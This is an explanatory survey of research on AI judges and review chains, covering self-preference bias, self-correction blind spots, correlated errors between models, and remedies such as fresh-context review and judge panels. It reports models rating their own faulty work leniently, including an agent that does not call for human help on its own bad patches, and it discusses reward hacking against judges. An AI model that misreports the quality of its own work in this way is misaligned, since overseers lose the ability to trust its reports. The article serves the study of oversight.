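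A model can also stick to its earlier answer when nothing in that answer reflects its style. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city by answering "a" or "b". They then asked again, and either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Averaged over several kinds of advice from a fictitious second model, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and there was no opposing advice.

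Seeing its own earlier "b" gives the model no new information about the city, so the extra confidence must come from having already answered. The model can't be recognizing its own style, because a "b" looks the same whichever model wrote it. Perhaps a model treats anything in its own turn as a commitment unless the text shows that someone else wrote it. A long patch would often contain such evidence, which a single letter can't, and that would explain why the two studies' results differ. To test this, researchers could have another program rename the variables and rearrange the layout of a model's own faulty patch, then put it back in the model's turn. If the leniency disappeared, recognition would be part of the cause.

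Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite weakness, with models giving more weight to advice that contradicted them than its stated accuracy justified. This may be why Guey and Bougault saw no defensiveness in their experiment, where models accepted or rejected correct fixes to their own drafts in the same conversation. A proposed fix challenges the draft, whereas a model asked for a rating must find any faults itself.

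### Why tests on fixed examples overstate reliability

Developers usually test a reviewer on a stored set of examples, because they can label these once and reuse them for every new model. Other models or people produced most of these examples. If self-attribution bias mainly affects a model's reviews of its own work, such a test will miss it even when it uses the same prompts as the real product.

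Suppose a developer wants an agent to call for human help whenever it rates its own patch below 6. The developer tests the rule on stored patches written by another model. The agent gives nearly all the faulty ones a 3 or 4, so the developer switches the rule on. In live use, the agent gives its own faulty patches a 6 or 7 and doesn't call for help.

The AUROC figures illustrate the risk. A same-turn test with Claude Sonnet 4 judging GPT-5's code would give 0.99, but GPT-5 reached only 0.89 on its own code. Claude being the better judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-5 also reached 0.99 on these patches in a fresh context.

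Khullar and colleagues did not test long projects in which an agent makes hundreds of changes, or systems that replace the early part of a conversation with a summary. A summary might weaken the bias by removing the original patch, or preserve it by including the claim that the agent has already fixed the bug.

### Does it matter if the prompt names the author?

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's message and varied only the stated author, telling the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on the ten-point scale, much less than when the patch was moved into the model's own turn. But Chae and colleagues found that labels alone reliably changed scores.

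The measured effects conflict less than the conclusions do. The label effect was about 7% of the scale for story ingredients and 2% for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues treat variation within a band of 0.5 points out of 10, or 5% of the scale, as minor. The effect on proposals would fit within that band, as would the small label effects that *Section 4b* reports for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Chae and colleagues used thousands of ratings to look for any dependable difference between labels, while Khullar and colleagues tested whether labels could account for a much larger shift.

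The remaining gap may come from the tasks. The originality of a set of story ingredients is largely a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the score than it does when a patch has a definite security fault. Consistent with this, the label in the story experiment had its weakest effect on coherence, the criterion closest to a matter of fact. The wording is a less likely cause because it was similar in both studies, but the models differed, and those in the story experiment were mostly newer.

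Models can also answer differently when a question is about themselves, even if there is no work to judge. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Their predictions about the generic agent were at least as accurate as those about themselves.

One experiment could settle much of this by varying a patch's position in the conversation and its stated author independently. Researchers would put the same patch either in the user's message or in the model's earlier turn, and state each time that the model did or did not write it. Saying that another model wrote the patch in the earlier turn should remove the leniency if a belief about authorship causes it, but not if the position does. Running the same design on story ingredients, with the same models and scale, would show how much of the disagreement comes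 from the task.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

Before a model can mark down its own work, it has to notice the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. In one version the user's message contained a wrong claim, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replied. In the other, the claim was at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, and the model could continue. The errors ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions. Tsui counted how often each model still reached the right answer and calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

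$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its error recovery rate when the errors are in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. In models trained to reason at length, the blind spot was small or negative.

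The two versions differ in whether a reply is expected, as well as in the apparent author. A user who states a wrong sum is waiting for a response, while a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its task and can stop without checking the answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's share of right answers from 57% to 90%, almost matching DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. Much of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to start checking. Tsui attributes this to training data, because the typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction.

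Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that distinguishes errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the "user" side made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift generally had little effect. He describes this as a signal of conversational role, not authorship, because the experiment can't separate the apparent author of an error from its position in the conversation.

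Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably lacked the knowledge to spot many of the others, whoever the text was attributed to. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many real errors a model would catch if it saw them as someone else's.

In a follow-up, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's written reasoning and, unlike in the earlier work, always told the model to audit that reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of the combinations, repeating it through at least one of these outside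 sources significantly increased how often the model said the claim was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, whoever seems to have made it. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the researchers separated the two effects:

| How the wrong claim reappears | Flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 16.7% |
| In plain brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
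| In a tag that names no source | 40.0% |
| As an entry in the system's memory | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart accounts for 23 of the 53 points, and the named source accounts for the other 30. In a separate check, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Warnings helped much less. When Chen, Su and colleagues told Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it flagged the wrong claim in 3.3% of cases, fewer than with the ordinary request to audit. With the best of three such prompts, which told Qwen to restate and then verify each intermediate result, it flagged the claim in 23.3% of cases. These results are a reason to doubt that telling a coding agent to be hostile towards its patch is enough. However, the prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* also has the agent work out the correct result from the bug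 report before looking at the code again.

In many of these cases, the model reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step, so changing the source had little effect on the answers. Silent correction is good enough for someone who only wants the answer, but not for someone who needs the reviewer to report faults.

The difference is smaller for longer documents. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them in either the original session or a fresh one. The F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false complaints, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, mainly because it found fewer of the planted errors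 (23%, compared with 28% for a single review). Song discarded one run whose records he could not verify. The planted errors were also not the model's own, so the experiment may have missed the kind of leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

### Bias over rounds of revision

Many systems have a model revise its work repeatedly. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. In their main task, a model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation, and revised it. The system kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ran from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one, and the researchers defined bias as the model's score minus the true score.

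One Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as a sentence about four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "at this point" to "currently" and then to "presently", but didn't correct the mistake. A human rater scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0.

Over ten rounds of translating Yoruba into English, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. These figures are based on a comparison with one student's ratings of 50 examples. None of the three models produced measurably better translations, although their English became more fluent according to an automatic measure. A model that knows little Yoruba can judge whether the English reads well, but may not notice that the meaning is wrong.

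The bias can grow even if the model doesn't come to favour its own work more. Suppose a judge is right on average, but its scores vary by a few points at random. If the system keeps a revision only when its score goes up, it will tend to keep versions that the judge happened to overrate, and the gap between the judge's score and the true one will widen. In a related test, Xu and colleagues had models write several translations and pick the one they scored highest. The bias of Meta's small LLaMA 2 rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32, which is consistent with this explanation.

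Each model also had only the latest draft or feedback in its context, not the full history of its revisions. A long record of earlier commitments therefore can't explain the growth, though such a record could add to it in an agent that keeps the whole conversation in its context.

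## What does the bias do to a chain of reviewers, and what reduces it?

A developer who doesn't trust a model to check its own work can add another reviewer, so that a fault gets through only if every reviewer misses it. But the extra reviewer may catch few additional faults. It may be lenient, and so miss more faults, because it wrote the work or is related to the model that did. Or it may be fair to every author but overlook the same faults as the reviewer before it.

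### A chain of two reviewers

Suppose a coding agent submits 100 faulty patches and two reviewers check them in turn. Each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the first reviewer lets 20 patches through, and the second lets 4 of those reach the product.

More get through if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates, and let *r* be the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. Then

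$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. In the table, which uses invented numbers, leniency raises both miss rates from 20% to 30%, and shared blind spots raise *r* from 0 to 0.5.

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation *r* | First reviewer passes | Second reviewer catches | Faults that pass both |
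|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 30% | 0 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 30 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Leniency alone adds 5 faults, and shared blind spots alone add 8. Together they add 15.5 rather than 13, because lenient reviewers miss more faults and shared blind spots make other reviewers more likely to miss the same ones.

A reviewer's score on a separate test won't show how many faults it misses when it follows another reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Out of 100 faults, 20 reach the second reviewer, which misses 12 of them, or 60%. Its miss rate rises because the first reviewer has already removed most of the faults that both find easy.

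Adding reviewers also means more good work gets rejected. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound patches, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chain rejects 19% of sound patches.

In chains of three or more reviewers, correlations between pairs aren't enough to tell how many faults every reviewer will miss. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of 100 faults, and the misses of any two are unrelated. If all three judge independently, 12.5 faults get through on average. But 25 get through if the third reviewer misses exactly the faults on which the other two agree, and none get through if it misses exactly those on which they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a general proof that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group of models is wrong.

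### How often do models miss the same things?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the same formula and measures its parts. Fifteen open models, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, judged whether fixed claims were true. No model had written the claims, so favouritism could play no role. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time on average. Independent errors at the same rates would account for 9.3 percentage points of that, and correlated errors added the other 4.0. The correlation was about 0.25, which would let 8 faults through the invented chain with 20% miss rates, twice as many as if the misses were unrelated. The models answered without reasoning first, and reviewers that reason might have a different correlation.

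Code reviews show the same effect. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that all twelve author models' programs had failed, so "fail" was the only correct verdict. The five largest judges, one from each model family, agreed with one another more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, where 0 means chance), so they must have tended to pass the same failures.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. A judge that has the wrong answer will still reject a different wrong answer, so an error is most likely to get through review when the judge would have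 made the same one.

Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured similarity as

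$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

where *c* is the rate of agreement, and the expected rate is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy.

The problem persists in tests from late 2026. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its errors varied independently around their average. But these average errors correlated between different models at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme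 values, and models from the same family weren't detectably more alike. Asking one model many times cancels its random variation, but the error that models share may remain even after asking several different ones.

### Ignorance lets errors through too

The dispute over how to measure self-preference matters less for a review chain than for a study of bias, because a missed error gets through whether the judge is biased or just can't spot it. In Roytburg and colleagues' re-run, removing all of Qwen2.5-72B's favouritism on general-knowledge questions would only lower its miss rate from 62% to about 43%, which is still far too high for a final check.

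Shared mistakes can also look like favouritism towards related models. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Such a judge can't react to an author's name or style, because it only compares answers. It still overrated most models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

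This makes one of Goel and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). For every judge, similarity and marks were still correlated (0.35 to 0.65) after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

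Goel and colleagues compare this to human interviewers who favour candidates like themselves, but ignorance alone could explain much of the pattern. Their measure of similarity depends on models giving the same answers, including the same wrong ones, and a judge without an answer key will accept mistakes that it would make itself.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Disguising an author's style can make a judge less lenient, but it won't stop the judge from passing a wrong answer that it mistakes for a correct one.

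### When verdicts become training rewards

A biased verdict has more lasting effects when a developer uses it as a training reward, because training shifts the model toward answers the judge favors. Suppose a model can write two equally good kinds of answer, and the judge slightly prefers the kind it would write itself. If each round of training multiplies the odds of that kind by 1.5, its share grows from 50% to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five, even though the judge's bias stays the same. If the developer then replaces the judge with a copy of the trained model, the bias may grow as well.

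Training a model against a judge also raises the share of the model's remaining faults that the judge misses. If a judge catches 80 of a model's 100 faults, training might remove 72 of those 80, but the 20 that the judge misses go unpenalised. The judge then misses 20 of the 28 remaining faults, or 71%, although it hasn't changed. If the developer uses the same judge, or a closely related model, for the final review, it will catch few of the faults that survived training.

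Averaging the rewards of several judges doesn't solve this if they share the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* explains that a shared error shifts the average without making the judges disagree. A developer who relies on disagreement as a warning will therefore miss the error.

There is little direct evidence about self-preference in training. Pombal and colleagues expect it to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work, but they didn't run a training experiment. A model trained on a judge's verdicts may also pick up less of the judge's preferences than one trained on the judge's writing, since Li and colleagues found much less preference leakage when student models learned from a teacher's choices.

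Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller supervisor models that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' average of 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between the two models, so that gap explains much of the raw correlation. The result still makes sense, because a supervisor can't correct mistakes it shares with the model it supervises.

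### Reviewing in a fresh context

The simplest way to reduce leniency is to move the review out of the conversation in which the model did the work. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, this made GPT-5 a better judge of its own patches. It takes little extra computation, since the reviewer needs only the work and a statement of the task.

Developers already separate writing from reviewing in some of their systems, as with Anthropic's grading agent and OpenAI's automatic reviewer of pull requests. A separate reviewer can start without the conversation that produced the work, which should reduce self-attribution bias. But if it runs on the same model that wrote the work, or on a close relative, it will probably miss many of the same errors.

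*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) supports this distinction. It reuses the 150 errors planted in Claude Opus 4.6's programs, tutorials and scripts. When Opus reviewed the work twice in fresh sessions, 52% of the errors found by either review were found by both. When one review was in a fresh session and the other in the original session, the figure was 60%. Removing the conversation therefore didn't seem to change which errors Opus found.

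### Adding a different model

The overlap between Opus and reviewers from other developers was lower, at 37% to 46%. Song also tested pairs of reviews in a fresh context. Two reviews by Opus found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

Working alone, Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, and 65 errors got past both. If their misses had been unrelated, about 54 would have got past both, so the correlation *r* was about 0.3. The two models missed many of the same errors even though they came from different developers.

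The improvement may have come mainly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song had complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The comparison may also be unfair to Opus, because the work was in Korean and a program matched findings to planted errors by shared keywords. In the run behind these figures, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Opus's correct findings.

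An outside reviewer isn't always an improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 score of 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for Opus in a fresh session. Opus did better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much worse on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms because they didn't know the author's tools. Using a keyword search, Song found that 136 of 1,995 false alarms were complaints that a feature or tool didn't exist.

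Gorbett and colleagues tested more broadly whether pairing models from different families helps, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing whether the two models share a family.

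The small gain follows from the formula. In the invented chain with 20% miss rates, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the faults that pass both reviewers from 9.8 to 8.2. Keeping a related second reviewer but lowering its miss rate to 15% reduces them to 8.1. An outside reviewer that misses many more faults would therefore make the chain worse, despite its independence.

These calculations leave out leniency. Using a reviewer from a different model family also removes favouritism towards related models, which averaged 6.7 points in the votes that Awuni and colleagues analysed. This helps most when the judge strongly favours related models, as GPT-5 does on code.

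### Panels of judges

Verga and others proposed panels of judges in 2024, after finding that several smaller models from different families could do better than one large judge. A panel dilutes each judge's preference for its own work, because that preference affects only one vote. It does much less to reduce errors that the judges share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r̄*, the number of effectively independent votes is

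$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

On the main dataset, the mean correlation *r̄* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would be equivalent to 1.96, and no number of judges with that correlation could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the main items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. The panel of 15 models in the Colombian law test also did worse than its best member, scoring 84.3% against 90.5%.

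These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because the researchers identified the best judge from the same answers they used to score it. A developer has to choose a judge in advance, and the best one can change with the task. It was Qwen3-32B on Kohli's main dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The average judge on the main dataset was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable answers to ambiguous items on which people disagreed.

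Even when all nine judges agreed, their verdict was wrong 9% of the time. A developer could have people check every split vote, but that would be 68% of the items, and the errors in the unanimous verdicts would remain.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel directly on self-preference. The largest judge from each of five families voted on whether programs passed their tests, and the majority decided. The table shows how much more often a judge, or the panel, passed the named model's failures than those of models unrelated to it:

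| Author of the failed programs | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio under the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The panel reduced the ratio for four of the five models. The same test on formal instructions showed no reduction large enough to rule out chance.

Favouritism probably explains only part of the panel's remaining ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5, since GPT-5 had only one vote in five. The other judges may also have found its mistakes hard to spot. Gemma's ratio of 0.4 is better explained by obvious mistakes than by a panel biased against it. If the panel's ratio for GPT-5 mostly reflects how hard its mistakes were to spot, GPT-5's own leniency is closer to a factor of 5 than 20. That is near the low end of the range that Pombal and colleagues found on tests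 that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed.

The regression doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that a panel's success depends more on accurate members than on a variety of model families. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which doesn't show how the panel votes. The coefficient for accuracy is also positive, so average self-preference was higher in panels with more accurate members.

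The way a developer combines the verdicts also matters. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote discarded many of those correct answers. Letting any judge block the work keeps a lone objection from being outvoted. However, it also leads to more rejections of good work, and someone has to decide which objections are right.

### Comparing one quality at a time

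Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than choose the better one overall. The answer that won on at least three of the five won the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a general impression more easily than five specific decisions.

They tested this on four judges that strongly preferred their own answers, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average fall for the other three, the two Gemma models and DeepSeek-V3.2, was 19% if the 31.5% is an average of four percentages, or about 10% if it is the fall in the average bias score.

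Part of the reduction could come from less consistent judging. The bias score counts only cases where a judge picks the same answer in both orders, so a prompt that makes the judge's choices less stable would tend to lower the score. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at picking clearly better answers, but this doesn't show how stable they were on close pairs. The paper also describes the original prompt both as asking for a single choice between answers and as asking for a separate score for each, so it is unclear what the new prompt improved on.

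The method needs no retraining, and its main drawback is longer output from the judge. It probably matters that the separate choices decide the verdict, because in Ansari and colleagues' medical study, criteria that the final ranking didn't have to follow made almost no difference.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a judge fairer. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results. In Khullar and colleagues' security tests, longer reasoning didn't consistently change how lenient Claude Sonnet 4 was towards its own code. Yang and colleagues found that a judge's bias sometimes increased slightly when it explained its choice first.

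In Pombal and colleagues' test of reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio rose along with its accuracy. Both rose almost entirely between the default setting and low effort, where the ratio reached 1.56. Raising the effort further made little difference.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. Chen, Wei and colleagues count how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers. Pombal and colleagues compare a judge's false passes on its own work with those on other models' work. Suppose reasoning lowers the share of faults a judge misses from 40% to 20% in its own work and from 20% to 8% in other models' work. The judge now misses half as many of its own faults, but the ratio between the two shares rises from 2 to 2.5.

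The higher ratio is a problem for someone comparing models, but a review chain usually benefits from the lower miss rate, even though the judge has become less even-handed. Reasoning adds time and expense to every verdict, so a developer should test whether it lowers the miss rate on the author model's work before adopting it.

### Correcting the scores

If a developer needs only a fair average, such as a score for a leaderboard, arithmetic can remove bias without changing the judge. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good programs, 40% of its own faulty ones and 20% of another model's faulty ones. If 80% of each model's programs are good, the judge passes 84% of its own programs and 80% of the other model's. Let *t* be the rate at which it passes good programs and *f* the rate at which it passes faulty ones. Then

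$$\text{true share of good programs} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - f}{t - f}$$

This gives the correct 80% for both models, but only if *f* is measured separately for each. Using the average *f* of 30% for both gives estimates of 83% and 77%, which widens the false gap between the models from 4 points to 6. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to calibrate each pair of judge and author model against known answers.

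The main drawback is the need for those known answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, correction can at best halve the number of known answers needed. Regressions like the one Chae and colleagues used need none, but they use the other judges as the standard and so can't remove an error that all the judges share.

Better ways of combining votes don't remove shared errors either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's reliability. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors.

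Correction is also of little use to a review chain, because it can estimate how many faulty programs a judge has passed but not which ones.

### Tests and other outside checks

Tests reduce the overlap more directly, because the result of running a program doesn't depend on a model's judgment of it. In the chain where two reviewers with shared blind spots let 12 of 100 faults through, a test suite that catches half of all faults, regardless of how hard they are for the reviewers to detect, would leave 6. A third related reviewer that catches half of all faults would probably leave more than 6, because the remaining 12 are likely to be hard for it to detect too.

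*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) applies this idea to investment, describing a system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and review one another's work. If all the agents run on one language model, they may share errors that peer review doesn't detect, and the 21 methods could become "a single hidden bet". The proposed remedy is to use models from several developers and add fixed optimisation programs that don't rely on a language model. The agents already use such programs to construct their portfolios, so the main risk is in the reviews.

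Some errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't expose the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A model trained to be consistent will make more of its errors this way.

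Tests cover only what someone thought to check, and many qualities of a text or design have no test. If a model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and its tests, the incorrect code may pass. A person, or a model that hasn't seen the code, can reduce that risk by writing the tests from the original request.
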